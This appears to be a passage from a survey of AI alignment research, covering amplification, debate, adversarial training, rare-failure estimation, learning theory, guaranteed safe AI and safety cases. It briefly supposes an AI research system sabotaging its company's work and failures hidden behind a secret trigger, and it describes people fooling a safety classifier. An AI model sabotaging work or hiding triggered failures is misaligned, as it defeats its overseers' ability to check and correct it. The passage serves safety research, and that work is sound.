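Human feedback is useful only when people can judge the results. Christiano's plan for people to delegate parts of a question to copies of a system became a training method called amplification. In *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei described an expert who answers a hard question by dividing it into easier ones for the current model. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly, so the expert can answer harder questions in the next round. The method worked on five algorithmic problems, but simple programs specified how to divide the questions, so the experiment did not test whether people can do this well.

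Irving, Christiano and Amodei's *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) contains a theorem and an experiment. In debate, two systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. The theorem uses complexity theory to show how debate extends what a judge with limited time can decide. Alone, the judge can check answers only to problems in the class P. If both debaters play optimally, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, which researchers believe is a far larger class. This works because the judge follows only one line of argument, and an honest debater can steer it to the point where the opponent's claim is false.

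In the experiment, a classifier had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9 percent of the time when two debaters, one honest and one dishonest, took turns choosing them. The theorem assumes optimal debaters and a judge that makes no errors, and the experiment used a classifier as the judge, so neither shows that people can judge real debates reliably.

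### Catastrophes too rare to sample

Christiano's proposal for catastrophes depended on an adversary that searches for inputs on which a system fails. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) tested this approach on a program that continues stories. Any continuation in which someone gets injured counted as a failure, which a classifier was meant to block. With a strict threshold, the classifier reduced the failure rate on ordinary inputs from 2.4 percent to 0.003 percent, even before adversarial training.

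People then searched for stories that fooled the classifier, and the researchers added these to its training data. This roughly doubled the time people needed to find another failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with a software tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without one. People could still fool the classifier within an hour, whereas Christiano's argument required a search that would find every failure.

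The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded in 2021, has studied how to estimate the risk of failure when a search finds no failures. If a model fails on one input in a billion, a tester who samples at random needs about a billion inputs to expect a single failure. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outcomes in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared two methods meant to improve on random sampling. They tested them on small language models, estimating the chance of particular output words with probabilities of roughly one in 100,000 to one in a billion.

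Importance sampling concentrates the tests on inputs that are likely to produce the rare word. The other approach measures the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to the extremes. Both did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling has to find some of the bad inputs, which may be impossible if the failure depends on a secret trigger. Wu and Hilton therefore argued that stronger guarantees would require new methods. They also pointed out that training a model to lower its estimated risk would generalize adversarial training.

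Taylor and Carey's scheme for testing controllers had used the same technique in 2016, but the technique is standard in statistics, so the resemblance isn't evidence that one work influenced the other. The later work is more closely connected to Christiano's problem, because it came from an organization he founded and addresses the same obstacle, the search.

### The return of theory

Vanessa Kosoy, who was on the agent-foundations side of MIRI's work in 2016, continued to work on learning theory throughout this period. One of her main subjects since 2016 has been the realizability assumption, which had limited almost every bound in the agendas. In her approach, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For example, it might specify that every second digit in a sequence is zero and leave the others completely open. Such a hypothesis can be true even if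 the full process is too complicated for any learner to represent.

The guarantee is weaker in return, since the learner aims only to do as well as it could in the worst case that the true hypothesis allows. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) proved regret bounds of this kind for a simple type of repeated choice. The idea resembles the partially specified models in "Concrete Problems" but comes from a different line of work.

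*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model, or bounds the probability that it does. This is more ambitious than the statistical proofs about components that MIRI had thought feasible in 2016. The proof still covers only the modelled world, so if the model of a power grid leaves out a way for the grid to fail, a correct proof gives no protection against that failure.

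Governments have also begun to fund theory. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project with £15 million for research and invited researchers from fields including complexity theory and learning theory. The project is connected to the earlier work both by subject and through Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, who was first author on the debate paper.

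Proofs of this kind may be useful in safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and other hazardous facilities have long had to provide them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument about an AI system: that it is unable to cause a catastrophe, that its operators' controls would stop it from causing one, that it is trustworthy, and that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. A theorem or an experiment can support one step of such an argument without establishing the whole.

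Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) worked through an example in *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate*. It concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work. The argument rests on four claims:

- The system has become good at the debate game.
- Being good at the game means that it is mostly honest.
- It will not become much less honest while in use.
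- The setting can tolerate some errors.

Experiments can test the first claim, and the second depends largely on theory about debate. To support the third, the developers keep training the system while it is in use, so that it can't go on making the same kind of error for long. A regret bound offers the same kind of protection. The fourth claim is necessary because the system may still make some errors, so the argument does not cover uses in which a single error would be catastrophic.
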